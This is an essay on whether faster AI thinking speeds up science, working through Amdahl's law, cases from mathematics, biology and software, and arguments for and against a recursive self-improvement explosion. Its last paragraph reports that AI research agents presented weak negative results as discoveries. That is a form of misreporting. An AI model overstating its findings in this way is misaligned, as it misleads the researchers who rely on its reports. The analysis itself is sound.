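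The gains can also run out. At its second-highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 9.4 minutes per task and scores 55 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. The highest setting takes about twice as long and scores 57. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. Checking work faster doesn't help a mind that makes the same mistake on every check.

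In a 2024 study called RE-Bench, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents made most of their progress early, while the experts kept learning from their results.

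The agents in that study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are long out of date. Newer systems can make use of far more time. Infobae describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and smaller helpers for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. This is Anthropic's account, and no human team attempted the same task under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show whether people or agents gain more from extra time. It does suggest that agents can now keep making progress for days rather than hours, at least in programming.

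### The speeded-up dog

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would produce a single human insight. He argued that speed alone is a weak form of superhuman intelligence. Some ideas may be as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a dog, in which case a human-like mind would never reach them, however fast it thought.

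The usual reply is that a faster thinker can search, check and learn more in the same time. The case for search is strongest when a right answer is easy to recognise. The puzzle with 30 switches has about a billion settings. Someone testing one per second would need up to 34 years to try them all, and a mind 1,000 times as fast would need about 12 days. But adding ten more switches would bring the faster mind's time back up to about 34 years. Speed helps much more if the thinker can also tell which settings aren't worth trying.

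Game-playing programs show that more search can make up for less training. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs of various strengths to play the board game Hex and found that one with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it searched about 15 times as much. Search also greatly improved Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Without search, its network was about as strong as the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, but with search it was far stronger than any human.

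AlphaGo Zero also learned from its searches. It started by playing at random, and after each game, training adjusted its network to predict what the search had found, so the next search started from better guesses. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. At an hour per game, one person would need more than 500 years of nonstop play to get through that many. In this case speed did improve the quality of play. But a Go program has the exact rules and the result of every game, which soon expose its mistakes. A mind thinking about physics without new observations has no comparable way to check its conclusions.

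People can write down results and build on the work of earlier people, which dogs can't do. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that this is a difference in kind, because anyone who can follow an explanation step by step can in principle understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper could in principle even carry out every calculation in a more intelligent machine's program. A language model with 100 billion active weights does about 200 billion multiplications and additions per token. At ten seconds each, one token would take a person over 60,000 years. A mind a million times as fast would still need about three weeks per token, and it might understand nothing of what it was writing. Even if Deutsch is right about what is possible in principle, some ideas could still be out of reach in practice.

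History gives better evidence that people differ from Vinge's dog. Human brains have changed little in the past 10,000 years, yet people have gone from stone tools to quantum mechanics, while the dogs living beside them have developed no science. A mind of human quality can therefore get very far if it has enough time. A mind a million times faster than a human's could fit the three centuries of thinking between Galileo and Einstein into less than three hours, but people also spent those centuries looking through telescopes and running experiments.

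## How much faster thinking speeds up discovery

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2008 that even a superintelligence would have to wait for its experiments. His essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, is named for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly was answering a story, told by some believers in superintelligence at the time, in which a new AI takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier brings it proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building more advanced machines.

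Kelly thought that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To solve a problem such as ageing, you have to know how cells age, and the existing data don't settle that.
2. Thinking about what the missing data might be doesn't produce them. Only experiments do.
3. Many experiments take calendar time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, and somebody has to build a particle collider before anyone can use it.
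4. So however fast a mind thinks, the world will often set the pace of its discoveries.

Kelly overstates the second premise when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle from theory alone. But no collider confirmed it until 2012, and in the meantime experiments ruled out other theories that had looked just as attractive.

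Kelly agrees that a superintelligence would speed up science, and hopes the speedup would be significant, but he denies that discoveries would come within days. How much faster thinking would help depends on how much of science is thinking. Kelly says it may be a small part, but doesn't try to measure it.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Amdahl's law works for faster thinking as well as for parallel copies. If thinking takes up a share f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the project as a whole speeds up by

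$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

A ten-year project with six years of thinking and four years of experiments has an f of 0.6. A mind ten times as fast would finish it in 4.6 years, a speedup of about 2.2. A mind a thousand times as fast would do the thinking in about two days but still need four years for the experiments, so its speedup would be just under 2.5. Faster thinking can't raise the speedup above 2.5 unless the experiments change too.

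If thinking makes up a fraction f of the work on a project, faster thinking can speed up the project by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f). This limit rises steeply as f approaches 1. It is about 1.1 when thinking is 10% of the work, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. A small change in the estimate of how much of science is waiting can therefore greatly change the estimate of what a fast mind could achieve.

### Ways to wait less

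Michael Anissimov, a writer on superintelligence, replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He accepts that science needs experiments, but thinks a superintelligence could run them faster, waste less material, run many at once and choose the most useful ones. It might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind learns from a thousand.

That figure is possible in some cases. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds slows a disease in mice, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time could take 83 years. Testing a mixture of half the compounds, then half of whichever group contains the right one, and so on, takes only ten tests, or ten months. An even faster method is to number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit, containing every compound with a 1 in that place. All ten tests can run at the same time, and their results give the number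 of the right compound after one month.

A mixture of 500 compounds would probably kill the mice, so a real laboratory would save less. But the example shows the difference between the number of experiments and the number of rounds, where each round has to wait for the results of the one before. Good planning cut the experiments from 1,000 to ten and the rounds to one. Planning could not shorten the month the experiments take, and that limit is the only part of Kelly's third premise that still holds.

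Laboratories already run many tests at once. Anissimov describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at the same time. If each test takes a day, the system does in one day what would take more than four years one test at a time. But such a system requires money and equipment, which a mind doesn't get just by thinking fast.

He also suggests that once a computer model of a process is accurate enough, a mind can experiment on the model instead of the real thing. Kelly had already objected that somebody must test the model against reality, which takes calendar time. Anissimov agrees, but points out that each verified part only has to be tested once. Engineers no longer build trial bridges to find out whether steel obeys the known laws of physics. But many simulations run slower than reality. A computer may need a day to simulate one protein for a millionth of a second, so having much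 faster computers would help.

A mind could also reuse old data, as Einstein did with the measurements of Mercury's orbit. Anissimov gives examples of inventions that came long after they were possible. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes are only about 400 years old. These examples suggest that people sometimes have what they need for an invention and still don't think of it. They don't show how often this happens, because we can only list the ideas that somebody eventually had.

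Anissimov also cites the Second World War, during which he thinks innovation was three or four times as fast as before, even though experiments took as long as ever. But governments achieved this mostly by spending more money and hiring more scientists, and several of the inventions he lists, including radar and the jet engine, date from before the war. If he is right about the rate, it suggests how much a rich society can speed up innovation by running more projects at once, but it is little evidence of what faster thinking would do.

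His weakest argument is that a superintelligence might measure time in microseconds, so our calendar time would mean as little to it as "squirrel time" means to us. But cells would still grow at the same rate however fast it thought.

In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement on The Technium, Kelly adds that the most innovative experiments often come from imaginative or persistent people, not the cleverest ones. That may be true of people, but a machine that doesn't get bored or tired should be persistent.

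In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten responded to a later essay by Kelly, which claimed, among other things, that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Felten replied that superintelligence could exist even if this is true, since a machine only has to outperform us. He is right, but the thinkism argument allows for such a machine and is about how much it could do in a short time.

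### The example again, with shorter experiments

Adding these replies to Amdahl's law takes one more number. If better planning, parallel tests, simulation and old data together cut the time spent on experiments by a factor e, then

$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)/e+f/s}$$

With f = 0.6, s = 1,000 and e = 5, the speedup is 1/(0.08 + 0.0006), or about 12.4. The ten-year project takes less than ten months, all but about two days of it spent on experiments. Making thinking another thousand times faster would raise the speedup only to 12.5. Halving the remaining experiment time would raise it to about 25.

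The fivefold saving and the 60% are both assumptions. The formula also assumes that thinking and experiments never overlap, but scientists often analyse one experiment while the next is running. Faster thinking saves no time during those hours, because the experiment would take them anyway. Running tests in parallel also requires enough equipment.

Choosing better experiments and running more of them at once both save time, but the first requires good reasoning and the second requires resources. Speed alone doesn't automatically provide either. A fast mind can still use its extra thinking time to plan better. At 1,000 times human speed, it would have almost three years of its own time to plan an experiment while one day passed in the laboratory. How much that helps depends on whether it keeps finding improvements after the first few weeks of planning.

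### What more intelligence is worth

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, takes a position between Kelly's and Anissimov's in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, he suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

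He discusses several things that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful, including a lack of good data, the speed of the physical world, the complexity of systems such as human metabolism, and human institutions. The laws of physics are an absolute limit. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of the others over time, for example by developing a cell test to replace a slower animal test.

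His main estimate is that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would direct laboratory robots and human assistants as well as analyse data. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries, perhaps one a year, which are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things. He thinks these discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and many don't depend on each other, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

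In the formula, a tenfold speedup with f = 0.6 requires experiments to take a quarter of their current time, even if thinking takes none. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on either spending much less time on experiments or choosing a field in which thinking accounts for about 90% of the delay. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because learning what nobody could deduce takes a minimum number of rounds of experiments.

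Amodei's leading example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool in 2012. He says that it had been known since the 1980s and that people took another 25 years to see its use. A much better thinker would surely have needed less time, but the example is weaker than it looks because a good part of those years went into collecting evidence. In 1987 biologists had only noticed some odd repeated DNA. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could do only because others had sequenced those viruses. An experiment with yogurt bacteria showed in 2007 that the system provides immunity, and biologists identified one of its essential parts in 2011.

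A scientist's repeated success also has another explanation. One great discovery brings more money, better students and a bigger laboratory, which all help with the next one. Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and the tenfold figure is a reasonable guess by someone who knows the field.

### Mathematics, where nobody has to wait

Mathematicians need no laboratory, so faster thinking can speed up nearly all of their work. With f close to 1, Amdahl's law puts almost no limit on the overall speedup. Fast machines sped up mathematical discovery in 2026, as we would expect if they can do so in any field.

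In May a model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. The same month, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that a system from the start-up Axiom had in some cases gone from an open problem to a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra then solved ten more problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

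The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result used as much computing as ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, uses in about three hours of thinking.

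Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but reports differ on how many. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third of the results had formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the work was published without full verification. The figures may differ because some count manuscripts and others count results or families, and OpenAI has kept adding proofs since the release. By any of these figures, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts that no computer had fully checked.

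Human checking has been much slower. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that one. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who began the Fermat project, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

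Even after Lean checks a proof, somebody still has to confirm that the code states the theorem the paper claims to prove. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

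Comparing the Navier–Stokes problem's nearly 90 years with 88 hours is as misleading as comparing five years with 30 hours was for Fermat's Last Theorem. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data, used their ideas and spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. If the sum is right, much of the speed came from a very large amount of hardware.

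A later result gives a better idea of how far a shortage of thinking had held mathematics back. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the second half and guesses that a solution is far off.

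OpenAI asked five physicists to assess the Yang–Mills proof, and on 10 November they accepted it. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

Machines are getting faster at checking proofs. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude Fable 5.2 later did in 30 hours. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but it grew to more than 500 pages and there were doubts about it for years. Quanta Magazine reports that it was formally verified on 10 November 2026. Axiom also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof so long that no human had fully understood it, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

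Human understanding has not sped up in the same way. One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation is NP-hard. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had understood it, or almost any of the other manuscripts. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her, told him that the paper read as if someone on psychedelics had written it.

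Whether this is a bottleneck depends on what the proof is for. If it only has to establish that a theorem is true, a machine can use the theorem in its next proof immediately, but people who want to understand why it is true may need years. So if the goal of mathematics is to accumulate proven statements, nearly all the work was thinking. It is less clear how much of the gain came from speed, because the model also solved problems that strong mathematicians had failed to solve after years of trying, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many copies it ran.

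### Biology, where the patients set the pace

The best example of reducing the need for experiments comes from biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In the roughly five decades to 2020, scientists determined about 170,000 protein structures. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these and then used it to predict new structures, many with about the accuracy of an experiment. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

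AlphaFold supports Anissimov's point about reusing old data, since the 170,000 experiments held enough information to replace many more. It also supports Kelly's point, because AlphaFold could not have learned without those experiments. Its predictions vary in quality. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with experimental data in 2023 and concluded that they are valuable hypotheses that speed up the work of determining structures but don't replace it.

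AlphaFold also provides a partial test of the story that Kelly was mocking. It learned to predict how proteins fold, and each prediction takes minutes or hours. No self-assembling factory followed within two days, or in the years since. Predicting a natural protein's shape is easier than designing new proteins that build machines, so this doesn't refute the story, but it shows that much work can remain after an AI solves the best-known part of a problem.

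In drug development, AI has mainly shortened the early stages. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule that acts on that target. The company says it went from choosing the target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, a stage that usually takes several years. The drug, rentosertib, entered its first full safety trial in early 2022. Results from a trial in 71 patients, each treated for 12 weeks, were published in 2025. They were encouraging, but a trial that small can't establish that a drug works, and larger trials take years.

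Suppose, in round numbers, that a drug takes five years to design and seven to test in people. Cutting the design stage to 18 months reduces the total from 12 years to 8.5, which makes the whole process 1.4 times as fast. If design took no time at all, it would be 1.7 times as fast. Moderna's covid vaccine is a more extreme case. The company and US government scientists settled its design in January 2020, within days of the release of the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised it in December. Instant thinking would have saved only those few days, although years of earlier research had made the quick design possible.

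About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so a machine that picked better candidates would produce more successful drugs in the same number of years. The evidence so far is mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mostly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% passed, roughly the historical average, though the sample was small.

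A drug that works very well is also quicker to test. As Amodei points out, trials are large and slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size:

$$n\propto\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

Here Δ is the average improvement the drug causes and σ is how much patients vary. A drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients. A smaller trial is cheaper and faster to recruit for, but it doesn't shorten the time a patient needs to get better. For a drug against ageing, the wait could be decades unless someone finds an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

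A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what an AI contributed to a discovery. Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told the *New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, several years of laboratory work came before whatever Claude added, and measuring the speedup from the day Claude started would leave out most of the project. Anyone who claims that an AI made a discovery in a week should also say who collected the evidence and how long that took.

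### Software, where tests are quick

A programmer can test a change in seconds or minutes, so faster thinking should speed up software much more like it speeds up mathematics than medicine. AI tools already write code very quickly. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

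Amdahl's law gives a rough reading of these numbers. If developers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and finished releases 1.3 times as fast, then writing code made up only about 36% of the work of producing a release:

$$\frac{1}{(1-0.36)+0.36/2.8}\approx 1.3$$

The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing the code, fixing what breaks and agreeing that it's ready. The calculation treats extra activity as extra speed, which may overstate the speedup because some of the extra code may be longer than necessary or never be released. The 180% is also the top of a range, and a smaller increase would imply a larger share for coding.

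Writing more software doesn't increase the number of people who might download it. People have only so much time to try new programs, and someone who already has a calculator app has little use for a second.

Faster coding can also create new work. Hao He and colleagues (2026) compared open-source projects that had started using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. The projects that adopted Cursor added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain had mostly disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by about 30% and the code became about 40% more complex, and neither returned to its earlier level. The statistical analysis suggests that these problems were a major reason the projects slowed down again. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, because it assumes that speeding up one step doesn't lengthen the others.

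Both studies are about people using AI tools, and much of the delay they found comes from the people. Developers have to read what the tool wrote before releasing it, and they don't read 2.8 times as fast as before. Systems that review and repair their own code could remove part of that delay, as machine checking has begun to do for proofs. But Lean can certify a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what a theorem says. Most software has no equally exact description of what its users want, and developers often learn this only from complaints after release.

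## Whether faster AI research speeds itself up

Some of the software that AI now writes is used to build the next AI. Unlike a new drug, a new AI can do the next round of research, perhaps in less time.

The statistician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Good with coining the phrase "intelligence explosion". People now use the related term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI giving its developers some help to AI building its successor alone. This section covers the disagreement over whether each gain makes the next one come sooner, and for how long.

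### The speed explosion

The simplest argument is only about speed. Ray Solomonoff published a mathematical version in 1985, Yudkowsky wrote a popular one in 1996, and the philosopher David Chalmers analysed it in 2010 under the name "speed explosion". Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines that think at human speed then take over the engineers' work. Two years later the machines are twice as fast. The next doubling also takes two years of work, but the machines now get through that in one calendar year. The one after takes six months, and so on:

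$$2+1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\dots=4\ \text{years}$$

Physical limits would stop the doublings before the four years ended, although mathematically an unlimited number fit into that time. If ordinary matter allows computers to switch about 100,000 times faster than they do now, their speed could double about 17 times. The seventeenth doubling would come about 15 minutes before the end of the four years.

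The argument assumes that doubling the speed of a computer takes nothing but thought. In reality somebody also has to build a factory for the new chips, which usually takes years. If the first doubling takes d years of thinking, and every doubling also takes c years of building, then n doublings take

$$T_n=2d\,(1-2^{-n})+c\,n$$

The first term never exceeds 2d, but the second grows without limit. Suppose the original two years were half thinking and half building, so that d and c are both 1. Ten doublings then take just under 12 years, compared with 20 for human engineers, so progress is faster but does not explode. After the first few doublings, the machines double their speed about once a year. This is twice as often as human engineers would, and the most that Amdahl's law allows when thinking is half the work.

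The machines might also find ways to build faster. If the first factory took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would take ten years of building in total, and growth would again be explosive. So the argument depends on whether construction time can keep shrinking in proportion or reaches a minimum. A minimum seems much more likely, since concrete takes time to set and a chip factory needs machines from other factories.

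### Better programs on the same chips

AI companies can also improve AI without new chips, by finding better programs for the chips they have. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research. If those systems found a way to halve the computation they need, the company could run twice as many on its existing chips the same day, or run them faster.

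AI software has been improving quickly. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. One estimate for language models is that training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Another estimate is that the cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a figure between these two and assume that efficiency doubles about every six months.

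More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes m times as much research as the one before, and lets the company run twice as many researchers. If twice as many researchers do research twice as fast, each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if m is below 2 and slows down if m is above 2.

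If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 23 months when m is 1.5 and nearly 17 years when m is 2.5.

Economists usually express the same condition with r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, which is the same as m being below 2. To estimate r, you divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a past period. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster, so that r is probably above 1.

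The answer is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. At that value, AI researchers running on a fixed supply of chips would keep progress going at a steady rate but not speed it up.

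### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points to a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. He argues that such a claim starts out improbable, so it needs very strong evidence.

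Past growth is weak evidence of future growth because fast growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is now about 8 billion. Its growth slowed largely because families had fewer children as they became richer. AI companies have so far used extra income to buy more chips, so their growth may not slow for the same reason, but something else could slow it.

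Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that rate took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as it had in 1971.

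The chip example supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. That makes r about 5, or m about 1.14. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly enough that chips able to do their own research would have more than made up for it if nobody had needed to build the factories. Drug research has a far worse record. We therefore need to know how fast ideas get harder to find in AI software.

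Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware improvements. Doubling every two years for fifty years improves hardware about 33-million-fold, and it isn't clear in what sense machines became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, which treats intelligence as a quantity that can double. Eth and Davidson's condition avoids it by measuring research effort and efficiency, though they still have to assume that doubling the number of AI researchers helps about as much as doubling the number of human researchers.

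Thorstad separates the hypothesis he attacks from weaker economic claims, which he says merit serious consideration. The claim that a software loop could run for two years and then stop would be one of these. Such a loop could put one company several years ahead of where it would otherwise be, though it would not produce a mind as far above us as we are above mice.

### Experiments need chips too

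Millions of AI researchers running on a fixed number of chips would have to share those chips with their experiments. Most ideas for improving AI don't work, and researchers usually find that out by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products, and the rest went into experiments and other unreleased work.

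This also weakens the estimate of r. While the number of researchers was growing, the number of chips available for experiments was growing about threefold a year. A method that counts only people attributes to researchers some progress that came from the chips. In a software explosion the number of chips stays fixed, so the extra researchers might achieve much less than the estimate implies.

How much less depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula in which L is research labour, E is computing for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other:

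$$R=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while E stays the same. If ρ is 0.5, research output rises about 266 times. If ρ is close to zero, it rises about 32 times. If ρ is −1, it less than doubles, because a shortage of chips leaves nearly all the added labour idle.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used about a decade of data on four leading AI companies to try to measure how well research labour can substitute for chips. Labour and chips looked like good substitutes when they simply counted computing power. They also tried assuming that useful experiments must be about as large as the best current models, so the same chips allow fewer experiments as models grow. On that assumption, labour and chips looked like complements, and extra researchers without extra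 chips would achieve little. The data can't show which approach is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Other evidence suggests that small experiments can mislead. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better algorithms had improved training efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If the best ideas help only at large scale, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually run out of ways to use those ideas. But researchers may have found such ideas because they had ever larger computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different ideas.

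Eth and Davidson accept that experiments would slow the loop but doubt that they would stop it. Better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If training efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Eth and Davidson give a similar answer to the objection that training a new model can take months, a delay like that of the factory in the speed explosion. A company that has doubled its efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. It can't use the whole gain for both faster training and a better model, so the loop would be slower than one in which training was instant.

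### What happened inside Anthropic

By 2026, people could observe the early stages of this process directly. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which has the best data and an interest in how people interpret it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that the company gives every new model. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible without breaking the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

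Claude also did well in a research project with a clear score, which studied how a weaker AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

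Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had made a bad choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the person had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure therefore mostly shows that Claude can often improve on a bad decision.

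In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude either led or worked closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and it did none of the work entirely alone. The figures are hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them.

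The index also measures who does the work, and a company can hand a lot of work to AI without getting much faster. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

### Open questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when an agent has no score to improve. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

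The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the human authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, found that they didn't work, and presented the weak negative results as discoveries. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

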